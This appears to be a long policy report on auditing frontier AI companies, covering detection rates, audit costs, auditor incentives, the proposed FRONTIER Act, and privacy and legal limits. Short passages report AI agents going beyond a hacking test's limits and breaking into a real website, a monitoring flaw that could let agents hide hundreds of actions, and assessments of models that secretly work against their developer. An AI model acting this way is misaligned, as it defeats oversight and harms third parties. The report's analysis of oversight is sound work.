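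METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

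An auditor who could test only the models on sale would probably have missed this acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from the public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The results of the unreleased models made that argument untenable. Anthropic had itself published an estimate of 1.7 times for the acceleration, and adding the newer internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9.

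But this does not prove a violation. METR based its estimate on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also treated some of the internal evidence as very weak, such as informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. After 11 weeks of deep access, experts could conclude that a report was misleading overall, but an authority that wanted to punish the company would still have to show that the statement was false by a definite standard. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

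In May, METR (2026) pointed out a plainer error in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. The report's summary of a staff survey counted one missing response as a negative one. Readers who see only a summary cannot notice a mistake like this. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Reviewers who work from a single document can find weak arguments, but they have to accept its facts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

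Sometimes the company itself does not know that a safeguard has failed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reported the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If an auditor had asked during those months whether the filters were on, honest employees would probably have said yes. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to send a forbidden request through the contractors' own channel or check the filter's logs against the full record of chats.

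METR also reported in October 2026 that outside researchers had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. In all these cases the developer gave the reviewers access voluntarily. Companies with more to hide may be less willing to do this, so these reviews are a better guide to what auditors can find at cooperative developers than at dishonest ones.

### The chance of detection by type of violation

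No study has tested auditors by planting known violations at an AI company and counting how many they found. The ranges in the table are therefore rough estimates based on the evidence so far. They assume a yearly audit by competent people, under terms that cover the duty in question.

| Violation | Chance of detection at level 1 | Chance of detection at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing paperwork | 80–95% | 90–99% |
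| Skipped test | 5–20% | 40–80% |
| Misreported result | 5–15% | 30–60% |
| Deliberate concealment | 0–5% | 5–20% |

**Missing paperwork** is easy to find because the auditor knows what should exist. If the law requires a safety framework and a report for each new model, the auditor can use a list to check for them. The estimate does not cover reports that become due only after an event such as an incident. The auditor would first have to learn about the incident, which may be as hard as finding something the company has concealed.

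**Skipped tests** mostly leave a gap in the logs. A level 1 auditor finds one only if a document gives the wrong version number or an employee mentions it. At level 2, the chance of finding one depends largely on how many tests the auditor checks. An auditor who checks half of the tests a company promised, and recognises a missing or outdated one 90% of the time, has a 45% chance of finding a particular omission. Checking every test raises that chance to 90%. A frontier developer releases few enough major models for an auditor to check most of the tests for severe risks, but incomplete logs and models that never leave the company would lower the chance of finding an omission. The earlier example, which gave the auditor a 30% chance of noticing that the company had tested the wrong version, therefore describes an audit somewhere between the two levels.

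**Misreported results** are harder to find. METR found problems in both of the Anthropic reports on automated research that it reviewed, but nobody knows what it missed. Some misreporting involves no false numbers. If a company runs a test ten times and publishes only the best result, the auditor needs the logs of the other nine runs. Repeating the test would help only if the published result were much better than a typical one, because results vary between runs.

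Current audits are least likely to find **deliberate concealment**. Brundage and colleagues do not expect a level 2 audit to detect sophisticated fraud or a long-running effort to hide something. The probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiments could not detect falsified answers from the answers alone, and by the rough conversion above they would catch about 15% of unfamiliar lies. Wirecard's auditor approved its accounts for about a decade. Auditors still have some chance of finding concealment, because forged records have to agree with records from other systems, and everyone who knows about the forgery has to keep quiet.

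A developer can also make an easily detected violation hard to detect. Suppose, as before, that a developer gains $10 million by skipping a test and that half of the violations auditors find lead to a sanction. If the auditor has a 60% chance of noticing the gap in the logs, the detection probability is 0.30, and an expected loss of about $33 million is enough to deter the company. But if an employee also alters the logs, the auditor's chance might fall to 10%. The detection probability would then be 0.05, and the loss needed to deter the company would rise to $200 million.

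Many managers who would skip a test to meet a deadline would refuse to forge a log, so better access to logs should still prevent many violations. To deter the others, the penalty for falsifying records would have to be about six times the penalty for skipping the test, or the auditor would need evidence the developer cannot alter, such as a cloud provider's usage records.

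## What do audits cost, and who should carry them out and pay?

An audit thorough enough to detect a skipped test would probably cost between $5 million and $40 million a year for each large frontier developer. The biggest companies could easily afford that, and a delayed release might cost them more than the audit. The value of the audit to an authority depends largely on who hires the auditor, because an auditor who relies on the developer for work or access has reasons to find fewer problems.

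### What public bodies spend

Governments have spent little on checking frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers, started in 2023 with £100 million and had about £66 million a year by 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some worked on frontier models. The US Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. These figures predate the incidents and new powers of 2026, so current budgets may be higher. A draft bill from June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private auditors, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

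Other industries show how much oversight can cost. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. The largest of those companies each pay their financial auditor tens of millions of dollars a year. The American nuclear regulator charged a little over $5 million per power reactor in 2024, plus more than $300 an hour for inspections and other work on a specific plant. The European Commission collected about €45 million from the largest online platforms in the first year it charged them for supervision.

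Financial auditors can rely on settled accounting rules and decades of practice. An AI auditor has to work out part of the method during the job, which costs more per finding. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, while the PCAOB oversees the auditors of thousands of companies.

### The bill for one developer

Most of the cost is expert time. In November 2026 the evaluation firm Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, or two person-years (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about half a person-year. Such work has no standard price, but the nuclear regulator's hourly charge gives a rough guide. An inspector who bills 1,600 hours a year at just over $300 an hour costs about $500,000. At that rate, Apollo's project would cost about $1 million and METR's about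 $260,000.

Each of those projects examines a narrow question. In a level 2 audit, auditors sample logs and read the records of release decisions, and they would also have to examine security, incidents and the company's other safety tests. The table gives rough estimates for one such audit a year at a large developer, assuming that a person-year costs $500,000 for an auditor, $1 million for the developer's engineers and lawyers, and $300,000 for an official.

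| Cost | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's staff | 4 to 20 person-years | $2 million | $10 million |
| Developer's staff | 2 to 20 person-years | $2 million | $20 million |
| Computing power | Repeating a sample of tests | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Official oversight of the audit | 1 to 5 officials | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | | $4.8 million | $41.5 million |

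The figures for the developer's staff and computing power are the least certain. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will cover the computing for a six-week assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, but does not give the cost. Salaries may also understate the value of staff time, because the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones a developer can least spare.

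For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, even the high total is less than 0.1% of turnover. For one with a turnover of $500 million, the smallest that Illinois covers, the same audit would cost between 1% and 8%. A smaller company should need a smaller audit, but it would still have to pay for much of the same expertise. By comparison, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites research that found the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on complying with regulation of every kind.

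These costs expose a weakness in the Illinois law. Even at the low end of the table, the developer's share of the bill is $4.5 million, more than the maximum fine for skipping the audit. A developer that cared only about money could therefore come out ahead by paying the fine. The fine would not deter it even though it would certainly be caught, since the law requires it to publish the audit report. Bad publicity would have to provide the rest of the deterrence.

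### The cost of a delayed release

An audit does not have to delay a model's release. The yearly audit in Illinois covers how the company has behaved and does not have to finish before a model goes on sale. An audit causes delay when it makes a developer run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or when a law requires an outside check before every release.

In the earlier example, releasing a model two weeks early added 1% to sales, or about $19 million. A two-week delay would cost the developer the same amount, which is more than many audits cost. If the new model would have added 10% to sales, the loss would be about $190 million, over four times the highest estimate for the audit. A regime that delays several releases a year could therefore cost far more than its budget.

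The developer's lost sales are a poor measure of what society loses, though. Some customers will buy from a rival in the meantime, which only moves money from one company to another. Society loses the extra value users would have got from the new model during those two weeks. This could be more than the developer's lost sales, because customers usually value a product at more than its price, or much less if a rival's model is nearly as good. There is no good estimate of either.

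Delay also affects competition between countries. O'Keefe and Frazier report the worry that the United States could lose its lead over China if it regulates too much. A two-week delay would hardly decide who leads, but a long wait for one of the few qualified auditors might matter more.

### Why it is cheaper to count chips

Some AI rules are much cheaper to check. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers probably got more than 100,000 of them into China in 2024. The agency responsible, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Grunewald proposes that importers hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and oversee. The auditors would visit data centres at random, compare the number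 of servers with the records and inspect a few servers closely.

Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. If each month's visits are chosen independently, a chip has about a 39% chance of being checked in any given month. Seventy visits can reach that rate only if inspectors go more often to the sites that hold the most chips. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 each. That is 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, and Grunewald considers it an upper bound, since auditors would look for cheaper methods. BIS itself would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program, although that estimate is very uncertain.

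Safety practices are harder to audit than chip inventories. A chip inspector knows from purchase records how many chips should be on site, and because the chips are interchangeable, can infer a lot about the rest from a sample. Anyone with a little training can see that a rack is empty. An auditor of safety practices often has no comparable list. Two release decisions at the same company may have little in common, so an auditor learns less about one by checking the other, and it takes an expert to judge whether a test was demanding enough. The evidence is also more sensitive than a count of servers, which adds the cost of secure rooms and lawyers.

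Some parts of a safety audit, such as matching each released version of a model to a test log, resemble counting, and a regulator with little money should begin with those. Chip counts could also help auditors check for hidden training runs, since an auditor who knows how many chips a developer has can estimate how much computing power such a run could have used.

### Can AI make audits cheaper?

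O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI progress will reduce the cost of AI regulation. AI agents could run safety tests, compile reports, watch for incidents and answer regulators' questions, perhaps more cheaply and reliably than people. Governments could then postpone expensive rules until the technology makes compliance cheap, a mechanism O'Keefe and Frazier call an automatability trigger. In their example, a law would take effect only after officials determine that an automated system can tell which models the law covers, with error rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per model.

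This would protect small companies better than a size threshold, because it limits the cost itself, not just who pays it. But as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap, in which case the law would take effect too late. They also list costs that automation cannot reduce, such as physical security, tests that need human participants and waiting periods fixed by law. Delay may be the largest cost, and automation would reduce it only where it comes from slow work.

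Automation helps the authority as well as the developer, since cheaper inspections reduced violations in the inspection game described earlier. But automated checks can still be expensive when violations are rare, because people have to review the false alarms. An error rate that is acceptable for classifying a dozen models can produce thousands of false alarms in a search of company logs. Suppose an AI system reads a million transcripts, ten of which show a real violation, and makes errors 1% of the time. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. If a person needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the review takes about 1,700 hours and adds roughly $500,000 at the auditor's rate.

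The agents also make worse mistakes than false alarms. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, later wrote that the output of the AI agents they had used was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. Those agents ran on a model from the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better. An auditor can check by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the agents catch. This test would be cheap and would provide detection rates, which are missing for human auditors too. An agent could still pass by recognising the planted cases, so the auditor should also avoid relying only on a model made by the company under audit.

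O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators might inspect a company less often if it uses an approved compliance system. This is riskier than the rest of their proposal. They would withdraw this benefit from a company that gave the system incomplete information, but a regulator that inspects less often is less likely to find out.

### Public inspectors and private auditors

Based on the table, auditing a dozen developers would take between about 50 and 240 full-time auditors. Governments could employ that many themselves. Public inspectors have legal powers, do not compete for clients and can read an unredacted report without the developer's permission. What they learn also stays inside government, where it can improve later rules. The main difficulty is recruitment, because people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. Funding is another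 weak point. BIS's enforcement budget has not grown in real terms while the trade in AI chips has, and a government that wants its own AI companies to win may not be eager to increase enforcement funding.

Private auditors can pay higher salaries and grow with the industry. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing private verifiers will improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite its rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law. But if developers choose their own auditors, competition may favour auditors who finish quickly and cause developers little trouble.

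The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let private firms do the work under a federal licence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It had not had a hearing by mid-September, when Obernolte hoped for one in November and a possible vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The duties rise with the size of the company, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

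- **All frontier developers**, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- **Large developers** must also follow a published safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. These are companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years.
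- **Very large developers** must also retain a licensed verifier, which judges whether their precautions are good enough. For them the thresholds are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending.

The spending threshold is useful because it covers companies that spend heavily on training but sell little, which the Illinois law could miss because its threshold is $500 million in revenue. The tiers also exempt smaller firms from the most expensive duty.

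U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would give verifiers more power than Illinois gives its auditors. They could demand access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report at least every six months. Each report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. Verifiers would also have to disclose any important limits on their access. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that refused an audit for a year could owe up to $365 million, many times what the audit would cost.

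CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirements. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the bill in more general terms but did not endorse it.

The bill depends on standards that hardly exist yet. Yearly auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", but few approaches are generally accepted. Verifiers have a harder task, because they must decide whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model, since nobody can measure that risk or those benefits well. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for verifiers. That may be long enough to specify which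 records an auditor must see, but probably not to decide how good a weapons test has to be. Starting with the yearly compliance audits and adding the verifiers' broader judgment later would waste less money.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI is already trying a voluntary system. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

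| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment |
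| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors have much less access than an employee. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

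The restrictions also cover what the assessors may publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that Apollo cannot report what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, had warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

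Some of the terms are good. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo may explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions, so readers will at least be able to tell how much the assessors had to take on trust. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee on the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

The larger gap is that, as thezvi observes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In the example of the skipped weapons test, Apollo might discover that the released model behaves badly and Transluce might criticise the test's design, but neither is responsible for finding out whether anyone ran the test. The assessments could still make the models safer, but they would be a weak way to enforce a law because the company being assessed approves the staff of at least some assessors and decides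 what they see.

### How a paying client weakens an audit

The bans in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act on tying an auditor's pay to its findings address only the most obvious conflict of interest, because an auditor that reports problems can still lose the next contract. OpenAI already follows such a rule. It stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had paid some outside testers but had never made payment depend on their findings.

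An invented example shows how strong that pressure could be. An auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for ten years. Reporting a serious violation would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $3 million. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that someone later exposes the failure, which would cost the auditor $20 million in penalties and lost business. The expected loss from keeping quiet is therefore $1 million, which is $2 million less than the expected loss from reporting.

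Few auditors would knowingly hide a violation, but they can more easily accept a narrow set of questions, take a smaller sample or believe a convenient explanation, which weakens deterrence just as much. Suppose an auditor with good access could notice 60% of skipped tests but lets half of those pass. The loss needed to deter the developer in the earlier example would then double, from about $33 million to $67 million.

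An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company it evaluates. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to do a broader assessment in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether that happens. For a small research organisation, access to unreleased models may be worth more than a fee. An evaluator that embarrasses the company could lose that access the following year.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

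The remedies that researchers tried together in Gujarat each change a different number in the example.

**Pooled fees** stop the developer from controlling the auditor's income. Every developer pays into a fund, and the authority pays the auditors from it. The PCAOB is already funded this way, through a levy on public companies and brokers based on their size. For AI, a levy on spending would work better than one on income. The EU caps its supervisory fee for large online platforms at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and several AI developers have lost money for years while training very capable models. The FRONTIER Act already requires companies to measure their spending. A charge of 0.5% on the smallest company in the bill's top tier, which spends about $3.3 billion a year, would raise roughly $17 million, enough for an audit in the middle of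 the estimated range. As drafted, though, the bill collects fees only to run its register of developers.

**Random assignment** prevents a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. In the example, the $3 million penalty for honesty would disappear. Purely random assignment is impractical while there are so few qualified auditors, because a firm that specialises in the internal workings of models cannot simply take over a security audit. An authority could instead draw at random from the firms qualified for each subject, or choose the auditor itself and move auditors to another developer every few years. It would first have to screen out firms with a financial tie to the developer. Each new auditor also needs time to learn the company's systems, which adds to the cost.

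**Repeat checks** raise the chance that someone exposes a careless audit. The auditor in the example would stay silent if that chance was below 15%. If a second team reliably repeated a random 20% of the work, staying silent would cost the auditor $4 million on average, compared with $3 million for being honest. The repeat checks would add at most about a fifth to the auditor's own costs, or $2 million at the high end of the table. They work better for definite facts than for matters of judgment.

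**Rewards for finding faults** are attractive but easy to design badly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments pay private auditors to check AI companies. In this model, if auditors earn a reward only when they catch unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave well whenever the auditors are vigilant. The auditors then stop earning rewards and stop investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors for every audit, except when they are later found to have missed something they should have caught.

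Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must lose its licence if a model it checked turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers good reason to record what they find, but also a reason to protect themselves by recording every conceivable fault, which could make the important ones hard to spot. The threat of losing a licence also works only if somebody discovers the failure. Most missing safeguards will never cause a visible accident, so without repeat checks a careless verifier could keep its licence for many years.

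The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. Those reports could show whether strict verifiers lose clients, but developers would still choose their own verifiers under the bill. Having the authority choose them instead would cost little more than the official oversight already in the table, and would probably improve detection more than spending the same money on longer audits.

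## What does inspection cost in privacy, secrecy and security?

An audit can do harm beyond its financial cost. Officials may read private conversations, a rival may learn how a developer trains its models, and a thief may find a new way to reach the models. Most of this harm happens only if something leaks, so it depends heavily on what inspectors copy and where they keep it.

### Users' conversations and staff messages

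Developers' logs contain conversations in which users discuss their health, marriages and legal troubles. An auditor who reads 10,000 random conversations out of a billion has a one in 100,000 chance of reading any particular one. A user whose conversation is read loses little if the auditor is a stranger who has to keep it secret, but could lose a job or a marriage if it leaks with their name attached.

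Much larger transfers are possible. In a copyright case in late 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details can fail to protect people's identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches.

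Safety inspectors rarely need broad access to users' conversations. They can check whether a company ran a weapons test without reading any of them. To find out whether a safety filter works, they can start with its alerts and a small random sample of the conversations it let through.

Staff messages are harder to protect, because an investigator often has to know who wrote them. In 2003 the US energy regulator published hundreds of thousands of emails from about 150 Enron employees, most of whom had not been accused of a crime. The emails included family matters and Social Security numbers. An authority can reduce this risk by searching only for messages about particular projects and from particular dates, and by having separate officials remove personal messages before investigators see the rest. It should also have no power to publish the remaining messages in bulk.

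### Trade secrets

If a rival learns a developer's training methods, the developer could lose a lead that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Society loses less than the developer because the rival can use the methods. But companies may invest less in research if they expect to lose the results, and a leak could also speed up a race that safety rules are meant to slow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave commercial and safety reasons for the company's redactions to METR's study of its research speed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what speeds up Anthropic's research might show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

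Inspectors sometimes leak confidential information. Between 2015 and 2017, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, told the accounting firm KPMG which of its audits the board planned to examine. Some of them had moved to KPMG or hoped to work there. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Frontier developers want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models, so the same temptation exists in AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for anyone moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction. An evaluator can also limit what its own staff know. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

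Developers have discussed tighter controls, such as having their own employees watch the evaluators at work or barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second rule would reduce leaks, but it would shrink an already small pool of experts and make each evaluator more dependent on one client.

### New routes to a powerful model

Everyone bears the risk that criminals or a hostile government will steal a dangerous model. An auditor who needs access to the model's weights gives thieves another person to bribe and another account to break into. Black-box access also carries some risk, because, as Goyal and colleagues note, people can use a model's answers to extract its training data, train a copy of it or find ways around its safeguards. The danger is greater when testers use a version with the safeguards switched off, as they often must to measure what a model can do.

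Evaluators have had security failures. In August OpenAI (2026) described accidents at two outside testers:

- Britain's AI Security Institute had given AI agents internet access for a hacking test. It found 19 occasions on which they went beyond the test's limits, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The institute noticed after three days and contained the activity within about an hour.
- Irregular, a security firm, had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into it.

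OpenAI's own test environment failed in July, in the attack on Hugging Face, so these accidents do not show that outsiders are more careless than developers. But every additional test site needs its own security, and an authority that orders tests should check that security before they begin.

An auditor's findings can themselves be dangerous. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Their full 61-page report would have helped an attacker exploit the system before OpenAI fixed the flaws.

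Government offices are not safe places to store such reports. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks, disclosed that hackers had read its officials' emails for more than a year. Some large banks then temporarily stopped sending the office information electronically.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging during a model evaluation, even though the logs would reveal an evaluator copying the weights. An independent body could instead keep an encrypted log and open it only if someone suspects theft.

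### Misuse by the government

Officials might punish a company for its politics, pass its secrets to a favoured competitor or search users' conversations for evidence of unrelated offences. An intelligence agency that learned of a weakness in a model might exploit it instead of having it fixed.

Records collected for AI safety inspections could later be used for other purposes, as tax records have been. In the early 1970s President Nixon's staff gave the IRS a list of political opponents to investigate. The head of the agency refused, and in 1976 Congress restricted who could see tax returns. In 2025 the IRS nevertheless gave immigration authorities the addresses of tens of thousands of taxpayers. A federal judge later found the transfer unlawful. A legal ban on reusing records therefore helps, but it works better if the inspectors belong to an agency that has no police or intelligence role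 and holds few records that others would want. The agency should also log which official opens which file, so that the inspectors' own conduct can be checked.

### Will staff write less down?

Employees who expect an inspector to read their messages may discuss problems by phone or in person. A similar problem arose in American finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission fined more than 100 firms a total of roughly $2 billion from 2021 to 2024 because staff had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, where the firms kept no records. Many people had evidently broken the record-keeping rules for years.

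The loss is greater if a company also tests less. For example, an optional safety test might cost $200,000 and have a 10% chance of revealing a serious flaw. If the company could be fined $10 million for having known about the flaw, and inspectors have a 60% chance of finding the test report, running the test adds an expected penalty of $600,000. A company that cared only about money would prefer to skip the test.

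A dispute at OpenAI shows how staff can become less candid even without a government inspection. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that staff might stop speaking openly. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified, but colleagues unsure of what they were allowed to share would have good reason to tell evaluators less.

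A duty to keep records solves part of the problem. After Arthur Andersen shredded Enron documents, Congress made it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. That law deters people from destroying records but doesn't require them to create any. For AI, the law should list the records a developer must create, such as a log of each required test with the model's version number, and the name of whoever approved the release. Staff could then keep casual conversations private without depriving inspectors of the most useful evidence.

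Developers have less reason to avoid looking for flaws if they are protected when they report them honestly. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. An AI authority could likewise promise not to fine developers for flaws they find, report promptly and fix. The promise should not cover a developer that finds a flaw and releases the model anyway, and the law should require the most important tests so that developers cannot use ignorance as a defence. Employees need protection too, so a confidentiality agreement should never stop them from answering an authorised inspector.

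### Legal limits in the United States

American courts give agencies wide power to demand company records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. Its demand must fall within its legal authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information. A company can also object that the demand is too burdensome, but courts usually expect it to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its business. A large developer would struggle to show this for a few months of test logs, but could more easily resist a demand for every message any employee ever sent.

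Entering a company's premises is harder. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires a warrant or the owner's consent, but *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed police to inspect a car junkyard without either. The Court made an exception for closely regulated businesses if the government has a substantial interest, needs surprise inspections to pursue it, and has a law limiting when, where and what officials may search.

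The exception is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It also held that hotels must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they face a penalty for refusing.

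Drafters of a future AI law should assume that frontier developers fall outside the exception allowing warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries, since few industries have had less regulation. Inspectors could still make surprise visits with a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the Supreme Court said that inspectors could obtain a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. A monthly random draw of developers would probably meet that test.

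The Fifth Amendment limits what the government can do with trade secrets it holds. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned research data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. Monsanto could be owed compensation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed secrecy, but not for data it submitted later, knowing that the agency could disclose it.

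A legislature should state from the start what information officials may publish and with whom they may share it. But warning developers in advance may not be enough to justify forced publication of their confidential information. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Giving officials confidential access is easier to defend legally than requiring public disclosure.

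### Legal limits in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties do not entitle a developer to refuse a valid request because the records are secret.

Data protection law also limits inspections, to protect users and staff. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds developers, and a parallel regulation binds the Commission. Both require a legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data, and allow no more data than that purpose needs. According to the GDPR's preamble, authorities should not request an entire filing system. In a 2022 case about a Latvian tax office that wanted data on online advertisements, the EU's Court of Justice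 allowed such requests but held that they must be limited to what is necessary. The Commission could therefore probably obtain a sample of chat logs to test a safety filter, but not a copy of all of them in case they prove useful.

The EU also gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves, which American companies lack. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove a violation, but may not make a company admit the violation. If the same rule applies to AI, the Commission could ask when a developer tested the released version of a model, but could not ask it to confirm that it had broken the Act. This limit would hinder the Commission little, because the test date matters more and the Commission could get it from the test log. Individuals have a stronger right.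 In *DB v Consob* (2021), the court held that a person may stay silent if their answers could expose them to a penalty of a criminal nature.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

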